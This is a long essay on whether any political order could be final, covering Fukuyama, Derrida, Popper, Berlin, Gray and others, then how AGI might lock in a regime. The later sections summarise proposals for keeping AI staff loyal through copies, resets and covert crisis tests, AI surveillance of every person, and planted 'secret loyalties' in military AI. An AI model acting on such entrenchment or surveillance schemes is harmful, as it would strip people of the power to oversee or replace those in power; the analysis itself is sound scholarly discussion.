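In 2002 Fukuyama suspected that machines would come very close to human intelligence, but doubted that they would ever have emotions. He told Walker much the same in 2025, using the writer Robert Wright's example of a robot with a heat sensor, which can pull its hand out of a flame without feeling pain. He called the Turing test ridiculous because it judges a machine by its conversation, which doesn't show whether the machine has inner experience. He thought it an open question whether machines could ever really have feelings, and had no idea how anyone would find out.

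Walker objected that people might act politically before that question was answered. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that one of the company's language models was conscious. If millions of people came to agree with him, they might win rights for machines whether or not the machines felt anything. Fukuyama answered only "maybe". He has reason to take the possibility seriously, since he thinks most political rights grew out of struggles for recognition, and such struggles succeed by persuading people.

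Walker then asked him to imagine that OpenAI had secretly built a superintelligence and that he could ask it for a better order than liberal democracy. Fukuyama thought it would probably get the answer wrong. Political intelligence, he said, depends on context, and what works in China may fail in India, or work in one Indian state and fail in another. He added that the best leaders also draw on experience that helps them understand other people. The point about context mainly shows that the machine would need a great deal of local knowledge, which it might acquire. The point about experience is stronger if understanding people requires feelings like theirs.

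He added that political orders come from trial and error, and that nobody can design the best one in advance. This is a sensible reason to distrust a political order designed by a machine, but it also counts against the end of history, because if only a trial can show which orders work, nobody can know that a future trial will fail.

### Delegating power to machines

Fukuyama told Walker that the "big issue" with artificial intelligence will be whether people give machines the power to make life-and-death decisions, and he suspected that they would. In a later episode of his video series, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, he treats this as a threat to humanity's existence and predicts that people will delegate too much.

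Fukuyama has long been interested in delegation. At the RAND Corporation in the 1990s, he and Abram Shulsky studied how armies let junior officers make decisions, because a lieutenant outside a village knows more about it than a general a hundred kilometres away. In a 2013 article he argued that a government should delegate more power to more capable officials. For example, economists at the Federal Reserve can use their judgement, while airport security staff need simple rules.

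Applying this rule to machines would mean giving them more power as they became more capable, which is the outcome he fears. He therefore needs a second condition, that people can check the decisions and take the power back. A general can dismiss a lieutenant, and voters can remove the politicians who appoint central bankers. People who no longer understand a system, or can't manage without it, may be unable to take power back from it.

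Fukuyama also worries about this kind of dependence in his memoir. Prospect reports that he imagines cascading failures among people who cannot read a paper map when satellite navigation stops working or repair a robotaxi when it breaks down. He builds his own computers and, as he told Mounk in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, used to make furniture. Such skills might help a household through a breakdown, but they would not help citizens overrule a machine that assigns hospital beds or chooses military targets.

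### Why a basic income might not satisfy people

Walker also asked about a world in which machines do all the valuable work and everyone lives on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state. Fukuyama said that the idea would "never take off", because people want more than money. They take pride in doing something useful, and they see a wage, unlike a payment for merely existing, as a sign that others value their work. This repeats his argument about recognition and resembles Kojève's view that the slave gained dignity through work while the idle master gained none.

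Fukuyama also rejects the premise that people will run out of things to do. He told Walker that human desires have no limit and that billionaires still get up in the morning. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, he argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to bring explosive growth, because growth needs many things besides intelligence. But unlimited desires do not guarantee anyone a job, because employers will have little reason to hire people if machines can satisfy new desires more cheaply.

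The evidence on basic income is more favourable than he suggests. In 2017 and 2018 Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month with no conditions. They reported more satisfaction with their lives than a comparison group and worked slightly more. But the payments were temporary and most Finnish adults had jobs, so the trial could not show how people would feel if nobody needed their work. Parents, carers and volunteers earn respect without wages, and a society without jobs would have to give that kind of respect to many more people.

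Ambitious people would pose a harder problem, because liberal democracy relies on business as an outlet for their desire to be superior. When Walker asked where they would go if machines ran the economy, Fukuyama replied that Trump and Musk had already moved from business into politics, with "terrible consequences". For others he suggested video games, where players can compete and take risks without consequences for anyone. He saw harm in this too, because he thinks many Americans now live in an online fantasy world and bring its habits into their politics.

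## Arguments against any final political order: Derrida, Popper, Berlin and Gray

Fukuyama came to think that science could restart history by changing human beings. Several philosophers have argued that no political order could be final even if human beings stayed the same. Jacques Derrida accused Fukuyama of switching between facts and ideals. Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, and Isaiah Berlin argued that no society can have every good thing in full. John Gray drew on Berlin's view to conclude that liberal democracy is only one of several acceptable ways for people to live together.

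### Derrida on facts and ideals

Derrida (1930–2004) founded deconstruction, a way of reading that questions the oppositions a text takes for granted. In April 1993 he spoke at a conference in California on what remained of Marxism after the Soviet collapse, and turned the lecture into the book *Specters of Marx* (1993). He saw nothing new in Fukuyama's theme, which philosophers of his generation had known since the early 1960s. Hirst and Houseman, in *The Anachronism of Hope*, recall that he derided it as a "tiresome anachronism".

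Derrida's main charge is that Fukuyama uses events as evidence only when they suit his argument. Fukuyama announces the fall of dictatorships as "good news", and he finds "an important truth" in Kojève's claim that postwar America and the European Community embodied the state of universal recognition. Both are claims about what has happened, but when the world wars, the massacres in Cambodia and the surviving dictatorships seem to count against him, he replies that he is speaking of an ideal. Derrida says Fukuyama defines liberal democracy "here as an actual reality and there as a simple ideal".

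Fukuyama can answer that events are evidence only about whether countries are converging on liberal democracy, and that calling it the final political order requires a different kind of argument. This distinction is legitimate, since a principle can be right even if people violate it. The rule that a court must hear both sides, for example, would be good even if every judge took bribes. Kolb (1994), in *Circulation and Constitution at the End of History*, adds that even a universal preference for liberal democracy could not prove that history was over, because people have widely shared other preferences in the past.

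The separation creates a problem for Fukuyama, however. If an ideal's failures are not evidence against it, its successes are not evidence for it, and the collapse of the Soviet Union is not evidence against communism. Fukuyama treats the collapse as evidence against communism itself, so he has to show that communist principles caused the Soviet failures, and that the troubles of liberal countries come from neglecting liberal principles.

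Derrida challenges Fukuyama to explain ten problems, which Derrida calls the plagues of the new world order. They are unemployment, the exclusion of homeless people and immigrants from political life, economic war among rich countries, free-trade rules that the same countries break to protect themselves, foreign debt, the arms trade, the spread of nuclear weapons, ethnic wars, the power of mafias and drug cartels, and international law that the strongest states apply as they please.

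Some of these problems do little to weaken Fukuyama's argument. The remedy for homeless citizens having no say in politics is more equality, and the remedy for mafias is stronger law. Others, such as foreign debt, arise between countries and would remain if every country were a perfect liberal democracy. In July 2015 about 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the terms that creditors had set for a further loan. Eight days later, with the banks closed and Greece close to losing the euro, their government accepted terms that were in some ways harsher. But the lending governments also answered to their own voters, in Germany, Finland and elsewhere. More liberty and equality inside each country would not have settled whose voters should prevail.

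By Fukuyama's test, a conflict like this refutes liberal democracy only if another order could resolve it. Derrida proposes extending international law to the world economy and letting that law limit state sovereignty. Liberal democracies could agree to that among themselves, so the proposal shows that Fukuyama's order is incomplete but does not replace it.

Derrida also claimed that oppression, famine and extermination had never affected so many people in absolute numbers. This was doubtful even in 1993, since the deadliest famine on record had taken place in China between 1959 and 1961. The World Bank estimates that the number of people in extreme poverty fell from about two billion in 1990 to about 700 million in 2019. More than half of that fall took place in China, so it does little to support the case for liberal democracy.

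*Specters of Marx* offers two ways to interpret the plagues. In the first, Fukuyama's ideal is sound, and the plagues show how far the world falls short of it. People would still need the critical side of Marxism to expose and narrow the gap, a task that never ends. Derrida wanted to keep this habit of criticism, which Engels had already applied to Hegel, and drop Marx's doctrines about class and the party. In the second interpretation, the ideal itself needs questioning, including what "market", "representation" and "human" mean in it. Derrida thought people need both interpretations together. The first is compatible with the claim that liberal democracy is final, and the second threatens that claim only if the questioning turns up a better principle, which Derrida does not name.

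### Democracy to come

Derrida hoped for what he called "democracy to come". He meant that no set of institutions can fully keep the promise of democracy, which is to count everyone equally and also to do justice to each person as someone unlike anybody else. He did not mean an improved democracy at some later date, or an ideal that governments gradually approach.

A housing office that allocates flats by a points system keeps the promise to count people equally. An applicant whose needs fit none of the categories can fairly complain that the office has not considered her as an individual. If officials decide her case on its own merits, the next family on the list can complain of unequal treatment. Better rules would reduce these complaints but not eliminate them.

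If Derrida is right, democracy's own principle will always give people a reason to change their institutions. This is an argument against the finality of any particular constitution, but it is less effective against the finality of the principle. Derrida calls the hope for justice and emancipation indestructible and says that it resists all deconstruction. Thinking that every order will fall short of democracy's promise, and that nobody should ever give the promise up, comes close to saying that the promise is final. Fukuyama could accept much of this, though unlike Derrida he ties his ideal to elections and markets.

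Derrida called for a "New International", an alliance of critics with no party, country or institution in common. Marxists complained that this hope was too vague, and *Ghostly Demarcations*, a collection of responses to his book, describes the idea as under-specified. People who want a debt cancelled have to organize and negotiate with someone, which is hard without an institution.

Derrida's hope rested partly on the uncertainty of the future. In the opening of the lecture, printed in New Left Review, he praises Marx for expecting his own theses to age and allowing for "the unpredictability of new knowledge". He had also learned from experience how unpredictable politics can be. When the communist authorities in Prague jailed him in 1981, he thought that "This barbarism could last for centuries", but it ended eight years later.

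### Popper on predicting history

Karl Popper (1902–1994), an Austrian-born philosopher of science, used the unpredictability of knowledge against Marx. He gave the name "historicism" to theories that claim to foretell the course of history from its laws or trends. He had criticized their methods in the 1940s, and in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he added what he considered a refutation:

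1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no science of history that predicts events as physics does.
5. Historicism therefore has a mistaken aim, and it collapses.

Mises Wire, a free-market magazine, discusses the first three steps and considers the second the key one. Popper's reason for the second step is that anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. A physicist who predicted the theory of relativity in 1890 would have had to state the theory, and so would have discovered it that year. The argument is convincing for the content of discoveries, but people can still predict that some discovery will come. Engineers, for example, correctly expected computer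 chips to improve for decades without knowing exactly how.

Marx and Fukuyama can hardly dispute the first step of Popper's argument, that the growth of knowledge influences the course of history. Marx counted knowledge among the forces of production, and Fukuyama's Mechanism makes science the driver of history. Some readers say that Marx described only tendencies, which other forces may check. If they are right, Popper was wrong to class Marxism as historicism, according to Mises Wire. The Soviet programme of 1961 was certainly historicist, since it set a date for achieving communism.

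Popper also argued that nobody can test a law of development on a single case. Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, quotes his comparison with a caterpillar. A person who has watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, cannot foresee that it will turn into a butterfly, and humanity has only one history to watch. Fukuyama could reply that he compares dozens of countries, but those countries copy and pressure one another. For example, the European Economic Community's exclusion of dictatorships encouraged Greece, Portugal and Spain to become democracies, which they did within a few years of each other in the 1970s. Countries that influence each other are much weaker evidence than the same number of separate histories would be.

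Popper's argument counts against anyone who is certain that the world will converge on one political order or that this order will last, because both claims are predictions. It does not refute the weaker claim that these outcomes are likely.

Finality is different because it is a claim about what is best, not about what will happen. Future discoveries cannot overturn some claims. Euclid proved that there is no largest prime number, so no mathematician will ever find one. An equally good argument that equal citizenship cannot be improved on would also survive the growth of knowledge. Hegel's progression from freedom for one to freedom for all is an argument of this kind, though much less rigorous. Fukuyama's argument that we cannot imagine a better order could be undermined by new knowledge, because by Popper's second step nobody knows what people will be able to imagine later.

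Popper nevertheless firmly defended democracy. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he valued it mainly because citizens can remove a bad government without bloodshed. He thought people should expect to make mistakes and should choose institutions that let them correct those mistakes. This defence does not depend on knowing where history is going, and it becomes stronger the less we can predict.

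### Berlin on goods that conflict

Popper allowed that a perfect society might be possible and that people had not yet learned how to build it. Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), an Oxford historian of ideas who had seen the Russian Revolution as a child, denied that a perfect society was possible.

Berlin's value pluralism holds that there are many basic goods, such as liberty, equality, loyalty and knowledge. It also holds that these goods can conflict, so that people can have more of one only by having less of another, and that no formula fixes how much of one is worth how much of another. Berlin and Williams (1994) explain in *Pluralism and Liberalism* that this rules out the common measure promised by utilitarians, who judge actions by how much happiness they produce.

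An American court case illustrates such a conflict. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three fathers from the Amish, farming people who live apart from modern society for religious reasons, took their children out at fourteen or fifteen, and the state fined them five dollars each. In 1972 the Supreme Court decided for the fathers in *Wisconsin v. Yoder*.

The fathers wanted their community to be free to pass on its way of life, and the state wanted children to be able to choose among different lives. Both aims were good, and any school-leaving age gives up some of one for the sake of the other. Money and better teachers would not remove the conflict, because the more a school prepares children to live elsewhere, the harder it becomes for the community to keep them.

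Berlin concluded that a society in which all goods coexist is a contradiction, not merely hard to reach. In *The Philosophy of History*, Crowder (2017) defends pluralism against Hegelian ideas of progress and contrasts Berlin's view with "monism", the belief that all true values will eventually fit together. Strauss had doubted that people could be satisfied in the final state because so few are wise. Berlin's objection would still apply if everyone were wise, since wise people would also have to give up one good for another.

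Berlin also thought monism was dangerous. If a perfect society were possible, he wrote, there would be "surely no limit to the number of eggs that should be broken" to make the omelette. This is a good reason to be wary of people who believe in a perfect society, but it does not show that such a society is impossible.

The argument counts most strongly against Marx's higher phase of communism and Kojève's final state. Berlin (1969) observes at the start of *Two Concepts of Liberty* that when people agree about the purposes of life, the only questions left are technical ones. Engels's prediction that the administration of things would replace government depends on such agreement, which pluralists do not expect.

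Fukuyama is harder to refute in this way, because he claims only that liberal democracy is the best order and accepts that people lose something under it. A review of Gray in The New York Review of Books asks whether tranquil democracies make citizens politically apathetic, and whether anyone would give up peace and the rule of law for a livelier public life. Fukuyama considers the same choice in his chapters on the last man and chooses peace.

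Pluralism still makes it difficult to say that one order is best. Suppose we could score three orders out of ten for personal liberty and for community. The first gets 8 and 4, the second gets 5 and 7, and the third gets 3 and 3. The third is worse than the others on both scores, so we can rank it last without comparing liberty with community. But the choice between the first and the second depends on how much liberty a point of community is worth, and pluralists say there is no general answer. Fukuyama could therefore show that liberal democracy is better than fascism and Soviet communism on every count without showing that nothing else is as good.

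Crowder argues that if history ended in a society that recognized all these conflicts, "it would not be the end of history", because disputes about values would keep producing change. This objection holds against an ending that consists in harmony, but it is less of a problem for Fukuyama's, since he expects disputes to continue inside liberal democracies. They would undermine his thesis only if they led people to change the basic principle.

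Crowder also concedes that nobody has proved pluralism. Berlin relied on ordinary experience, which covers only the past, and further reflection might one day show how conflicting values fit together. Crowder thinks this unlikely after more than two thousand years of philosophy. He adds that people feel regret even after making the best possible choice, which they would not do if the good they gave up had simply counted for less on a common scale. According to First Things' *The One and the Many*, Berlin occasionally wrote that a perfect society is incoherent "at any rate in terrestrial terms".

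The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took the opposite view in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He argued that values do not conflict once we understand them correctly. For example, a ban on murder does not reduce liberty, because liberty never included a right to kill. Someone could similarly say that parents' freedom never included a right to keep their children out of high school. The argument works for murder but is less persuasive for the Amish, because a father whose children all leave for the city has lost something that mattered, whether or not we call it a freedom.

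### Gray on peace between ways of life

John Gray, a British political philosopher born in 1948, began as a defender of liberalism but later used Berlin's pluralism to argue against the view that it is best for everyone. In October 1989, writing in the American magazine *National Review*, he rejected Fukuyama's essay and predicted a return to older conflicts over nation and religion. He set out his alternative in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000).

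Gray argues that if nobody can rank the basic goods, nobody can rank all the ways of life that combine them. Liberal societies value personal choice highly, while others give more weight to family duty, religious devotion or social peace, and some of these may be no worse for it. On this view, liberalism is one way of life among several, and there is no general justification for replacing the others with it. This counts against convergence on liberalism as well as its finality, because if Gray is right, people have no reason to want every country to become liberal.

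Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, reproduces the passage that gave Gray's book its title. One face of liberalism is the search for agreement on the best way of life and for a single regime that suits everyone, which Gray finds in Locke and Kant. The other is the search for terms of peace between people who live differently, which he finds in Hobbes and Hume and thinks many kinds of regime can pursue. He calls this second project *modus vivendi*, a Latin phrase for an arrangement that lets people live together without settling their differences. In its account of the second face, the London Review of Books (2001) describes such an arrangement as the best that politics can offer "most of the time".

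The Ottoman Empire shows that people can have such a peace without liberalism. For centuries its sultans let Orthodox Christians, Armenians and Jews run many of their own affairs, and Jews whom Spain had expelled in 1492 found refuge there. But the system protected communities much better than it protected individuals. A Muslim who became a Christian faced execution until 1844, when the sultan promised to end the practice. Peace between communities would not have helped such a convert, or an Amish girl who wanted to stay at school, because they needed the freedom to leave.

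Gray also has trouble explaining why peace should come first. If no good outranks the others everywhere, a people that honours conquest or holy war has no reason to accept his terms. He can plausibly reply that almost every way of life needs peace to survive. But this reply relies on interests that all human beings share, and many liberals defend rights on the same basis.

In the same book, Gray says that a legitimate government today needs the rule of law and representative institutions, and that its citizens must be able to remove it without violence. China's government would fail this test, and most liberal democracies would pass it. In practice, his minimum standard is not very far from Fukuyama's ideal, although it requires less individual freedom.

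### Liberalism as a framework for disagreement

Gray's liberal critics answer that if people will always disagree about how to live, they have a reason to want liberal institutions, which let them disagree safely. Crowder (1998), in *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism*, accepts that pluralism undermines some traditional defences of liberalism but argues that Gray exaggerates its effect on more recent ones. Crowder (2006), in *Gray and the Politics of Pluralism*, traces Gray's move from Berlin's position to the idea that liberalism is "no more than one legitimate political form among others".

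In his 2017 article, Crowder admits that universal values alone cannot justify liberalism, since a society that forbids slavery and arbitrary killing may still be illiberal. He argues mainly that if many goods are genuine, a society should let people pursue as many of them as it can, and that liberal rights do this better than the alternatives. He adds that people need to be able to think for themselves, because no tradition or formula settles how to choose among these goods.

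The argument is weakest where it moves from the variety of goods in the world to variety inside each society. The world might contain more ways of life if some countries were run like monasteries and others were not. *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism* criticizes Crowder and the American political theorist William Galston for drawing a political programme from a theory about the nature of value. In *The Value-Pluralism and Liberalism Problem Revisited*, Polanowska-Sygulska (2019) concludes that pluralism and liberalism overlap in practice, though neither implies or excludes the other.

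Galston and Crowder also disagree about what a liberal society should tolerate. Galston gives priority to letting groups live by their own values, provided that their members can leave, and he defends the Supreme Court's decision to let Amish parents take their children out of school early. Crowder puts more weight on personal autonomy, which would favour keeping the children in school for longer. Liberal institutions therefore do not leave every conflict open, because someone has to set a school-leaving age and any age favours one way of life over another.

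The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) had a different reason for expecting disagreement to last. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argues that reasonable people who think freely will reach different conclusions about religion and morality, because the evidence is complicated and their experiences differ. He thought that free institutions produce this disagreement and that only a government that used force could end it. According to a review from the Hoover Institution, Gray puts Rawls with Locke among those who want one regime for everyone, but Rawls does not claim in *Political Liberalism* that liberals have found the best way of life.

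Rawls also explains why a *modus vivendi* may not be enough. He says that while Catholics and Protestants both still wanted rulers to enforce the true religion, they tolerated each other only when neither could win. French history supports his claim. The Edict of Nantes gave Protestants limited rights in 1598, after decades of civil war. Louis XIV revoked it in 1685, when they had become too weak to resist, and perhaps 200,000 fled the country.

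Rawls thought a lasting peace requires believers to find reasons in their own faith to support equal freedom. He called this an overlapping consensus. Nineteenth-century popes condemned religious freedom, but in 1965 the Catholic Church declared that it follows from the dignity of the person. The change shows that an old and powerful institution can come to support liberal rights for its own reasons, though not that every religion will.

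### Mouffe on conflict as a condition of democracy

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks Rawls still hopes for too much agreement. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she argues that every consensus excludes somebody, and that liberals disguise this when they call the excluded views unreasonable. She takes from Carl Schmitt the idea that politics always divides people into "us" and "them", but she denies that the two sides must be enemies. In a healthy democracy, she thinks, they are adversaries who try to defeat each other but accept each other's right to compete. She calls this "agonism", from the Greek word for a contest.

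Mouffe warns that if the main parties offer voters no real choice, conflict will return in worse forms, especially over national identity. One of her examples is Austria, where the two largest parties had governed together for much of the postwar period and shared out public jobs among their supporters. In 1999 the far-right Freedom Party won 27 per cent of the vote after campaigning against this arrangement, and it entered the government a few months later. On Mouffe's account, the dull future that Fukuyama feared would hardly be democratic and would soon give way to new conflict.

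Conflict alone does not protect democracy. American parties have moved much further apart since the 1990s, giving voters a clearer choice, yet the country's democracy has weakened. Mouffe can answer that many Americans now treat their opponents as enemies rather than adversaries. But then the rules that adversaries share protect democracy, and conflict is safe only because of those rules. Mouffe herself says that adversaries must share a commitment to liberty and equality, even though they interpret it differently. Her position is closer to Rawls's than her criticism of him suggests.

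### Is the framework itself a final order?

If people will always disagree about how to live, they will always need institutions that let them disagree without violence. This is itself a claim of finality, but a weaker one than Fukuyama's, because it does not imply that citizens will be satisfied or that conflicts will end. Popper's argument supports it, because people who cannot foresee what they will learn have good reason to keep their decisions open to revision.

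The claim holds more securely for the framework's purpose than for its present institutions. Ireland has used assemblies of citizens chosen largely by lot to discuss questions that divided its politicians, including abortion, before voters decided them in referendums. Such assemblies might keep disagreement open better than elections do. If they one day replaced elected parliaments, Fukuyama would be wrong about an important part of liberal democracy, but the liberal answer to Gray would still hold.

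People also disagree about the framework itself, including whether judges may overrule a majority, who may become a citizen and how far money may influence elections. These disputes fit Huntington's prediction that liberals would divide after their victory. A theocrat who thinks that error has no rights cannot accept the framework at all, and he can fairly say that it is not neutral towards him. Its defenders have to answer that it allows him to worship and persuade, whereas his order would allow them neither.

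Germany's constitution of 1949 shows how far a state can go in protecting such a framework. Because parliament had voted in 1933 to let Hitler's government make laws on its own, the drafters barred any amendment that affects the principles of human dignity and democracy, even one that every member of parliament supports. But under its last article, the constitution will lapse when the German people freely adopt another. A framework that citizens remain free to replace may be the best possible one, but nothing guarantees that it will last.

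## Could artificial intelligence make a political order permanent?

Some writers think artificial intelligence could guarantee that a political order lasts, which no constitution has been able to do. They use the term lock-in for a situation where some feature of the world, such as its ruling values, becomes fixed for a very long time. Kojève expected his final state to last because its citizens would be satisfied, and Fukuyama argues that liberal democracy has no better rival. But a locked-in order could last even if most people hated it and knew of a better one, because they would have no way to change it.

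The philosopher Toby Ord defined lock-in in 2020 as the point at which key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change". This definition is hard to apply if rulers create citizens who don't want change, because it is unclear whether those citizens are unable to change things or merely unwilling. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, therefore defines lock-in by what a very well-informed observer could predict. Before lock-in, some feature of the future could turn out in many ways, and afterwards only a few remain likely. By this definition, a popular order can be locked in. According to a survey of definitions on the forum GreaterWrong, Ord counts one such case, which he calls a "desired dystopia", as a catastrophe. People in a desired dystopia, such as the one in Huxley's *Brave New World*, want the world they have although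 it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

### How machines could preserve an order

Finnveden and his co-authors assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is developed, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that AGI would make extremely long-lasting institutions feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would build one. In the past, governments fell because foreign armies invaded, rulers died, new technologies favoured people with other values, or soldiers and subjects rebelled. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, fell after twelve years because it lost a war. Finnveden and his co-authors think AGI could remove all these causes.

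Founders who want their political order to stay the same need an exact record of their values. A written text doesn't preserve its author's judgement, so nobody can ask the writers of the Bible, for example, about nuclear weapons. With AGI, founders could store a mind that knows their values well enough to rule on new cases.

Digital records also resist decay. Suppose that each copy of a stored digit has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong when a computer checks it. If the computer keeps three copies and follows the majority, it gets the digit wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, the error rate falls to about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so founders would also keep copies on different continents, where no single fire or earthquake could destroy them all.

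The founders also need staff whose goals do not change. Human officials have ambitions of their own, but AI systems could do all the work a government needs. Finnveden and his co-authors admit that an AI that keeps learning may develop new goals. For important decisions, the institution could restart copies of the original AI, give them different summaries of the facts, and compare their verdicts. It could also reset its working systems often and have other copies supervise them. If an argument still swayed the systems, the institution could keep them from encountering it. A very cautious institution could halt work in philosophy, or even the development of technology, to avoid questions its founders had not foreseen.

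Finally, the institution has to stop anyone from overthrowing it. By assumption, it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would need to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space. If necessary, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, computing power comparable to a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent. At that price, watching one person constantly would cost almost 88,000 dollars a year, about seven times world output per head. But by the estimates Finnveden and his co-authors cite, the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the annual cost per person would fall to about 2,400 dollars after twenty years.

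Such an institution would require people to invent AGI and learn to make it reliably pursue the goals they give it. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would then have to agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself. If all this happens, the three writers think it could last for at least millions of years and perhaps trillions. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society that accepts stagnation has little reason to change. They think there is at least a 20 per cent chance that a society could be stable for trillions of years. They consider their arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less certain of the one about loyal machines. The machines they assume do not exist yet, although Dario Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power".

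### Confucian China and copies of Stalin

The philosopher William MacAskill made "value lock-in" a central theme of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book on how people today should act for the sake of the distant future. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes MacAskill's comparison of history to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes but may cool and set. Schliesser calls it contentious that society is now relatively easy to shape and that history moves from early flexibility to later rigidity.

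MacAskill's main historical example is ancient China, where several schools of thought competed. The Mohists taught that people should care about others as much as themselves, and the Legalists wanted a strong state with harsh laws. The state of Qin, under Legalist influence, completed its conquest of China in 221 BC and suppressed the other schools. Its dynasty fell fifteen years later, and Confucianism eventually won the support of the Han emperors. According to the script of a video based on the book, every later dynasty embraced Confucianism until the last one ended in 1912.

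The example of Confucianism is good evidence that a set of values can win partly by luck and remain influential for two thousand years, but weaker evidence that values can become fixed. Tang emperors also supported Buddhism and Daoism, and later scholars changed Confucian doctrine so much that historians call the result Neo-Confucianism. In 1905, ten years after China lost a war to a modernized Japan, the government abolished the examinations in the Confucian classics that it used to choose officials. Fukuyama's Mechanism explains this change well, but it depends on there being a foreign power that can defeat the state.

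MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research organization that studies how advanced AI could change the world. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he finds "lock-in" an awkward term. It suggests that nobody could change the order, but he thinks a central case is one in which the people in power could change it and never do. In his example, Stalin is able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies, so his death does not end his rule.

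Long life alone would probably help dictators less than this example suggests. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than old age, so the copies in the army and police would protect Stalin better than his own immortality would.

MacAskill also thinks that rulers could design the next generation to support them, and then would not need to spy on anyone. These citizens would be fully satisfied by Kojève's test, which is a strong reason to reject the test.

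Rulers could also make their power permanent in stages. If they could count on ten years, they could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the variation in how good the long-term future could be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This estimate is his own judgement rather than a calculation from data.

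### Errors, rivals and discoveries

Majority voting among copies corrects random errors, but not a mistake that every copy shares. If the founders describe their values badly, or the AI misunderstands them in a situation nobody tested, all the copies may agree on the wrong answer. Finnveden and his co-authors propose testing the AI in simulated crises that it cannot tell from real ones. They concede that testers cannot create every situation in advance, and rely on supervision and better tools for reading an AI's internal workings to make up for this. The possibility of shared mistakes is a good reason to doubt that founders would get the order they wanted, but a weaker reason to doubt lock-in itself, because a flawed order might last just as long.

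The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AGI would produce stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change. He can easily imagine a world of competing immortals in which no single power imposes its values on the rest. He thinks MacAskill's argument depends on one AI improving so quickly that it overtakes everyone else, and he is sceptical of such scenarios.

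In 2025 MacAskill argued that a political order could be locked in without a single ruler. If defence became much easier than attack, each power could keep what it had. Two countries could also build a treaty into the AI systems that run their armies and police. Hegel objected that a league of nations depends on its members' continued agreement. Such a treaty would answer his objection, because the AI-run armies would not break it.

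But each side would first have to verify the other's machines. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns of "secret loyalties", hidden goals that someone has planted in an AI for their own advantage, and recommends audits to find them. A government that cannot rule out secret loyalties in its own military AI is unlikely to trust a rival's. Rivalry therefore makes a single worldwide order less likely, but it does not help people whose own government makes its rule permanent.

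Popper's argument that nobody can foresee future knowledge raises another difficulty, since a regime cannot prepare for a weapon or an idea that nobody has thought of. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that technology may one day reach a stage where little is left to discover, and that until then a dominant power could forbid research it fears. The first reply is speculative, because nobody knows how much remains to be discovered. The second is stronger, because in Fukuyama's account giving up science is dangerous for a state that has rivals, and a world power would have none. A ban on research might leave its subjects defenceless against a new disease, but the disease could not harm the machines enforcing the ban.

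### Do chatbots narrow what people believe?

An order could also become permanent without anyone planning it, if people gradually lost the ability to think of alternatives. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might cause this. Companies train the models on what people write, people pick up opinions from the models, and companies train new models on what those people write. Users may take a chatbot's agreement as independent support for their views, even though it is partly repeating their own views back to them.

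In a mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues, one chatbot and many users try to estimate an unknown number from their own imperfect measurements. Each user gives some weight to the chatbot's opinion, and the chatbot gives some weight to each user's. The researchers prove that if the number of users multiplied by both weights is more than 1, the group is certain not to settle on the true number. Otherwise, it eventually does. With 100 users, the product is exactly 1 if both weights are 0.1, and 4 if both are 0.2. Above the threshold, new measurements do not correct the group's error, because its confidence in the repeated opinions grows faster than the evidence.

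The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each simulated person had an opinion on a question from an internet debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. They all consulted an authority that seemed to be an expert but got its views from the group. On all four questions, opinions ended up close together near one extreme. But the same model simulated every person and followed instructions about how far to trust the authority, so this result may show little about how real people behave.

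The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations by about 167,000 people and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in their messages. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three version changes they could test. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

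The researchers call their evidence preliminary, and a year of declining variety is far from lock-in. Still, Fukuyama's argument relies on our inability to imagine a better order than liberal democracy. If people got most of their ideas from systems that repeat common opinions, their failure to imagine an alternative would be even weaker evidence that none exists.

### Amodei's "eternal 1991"

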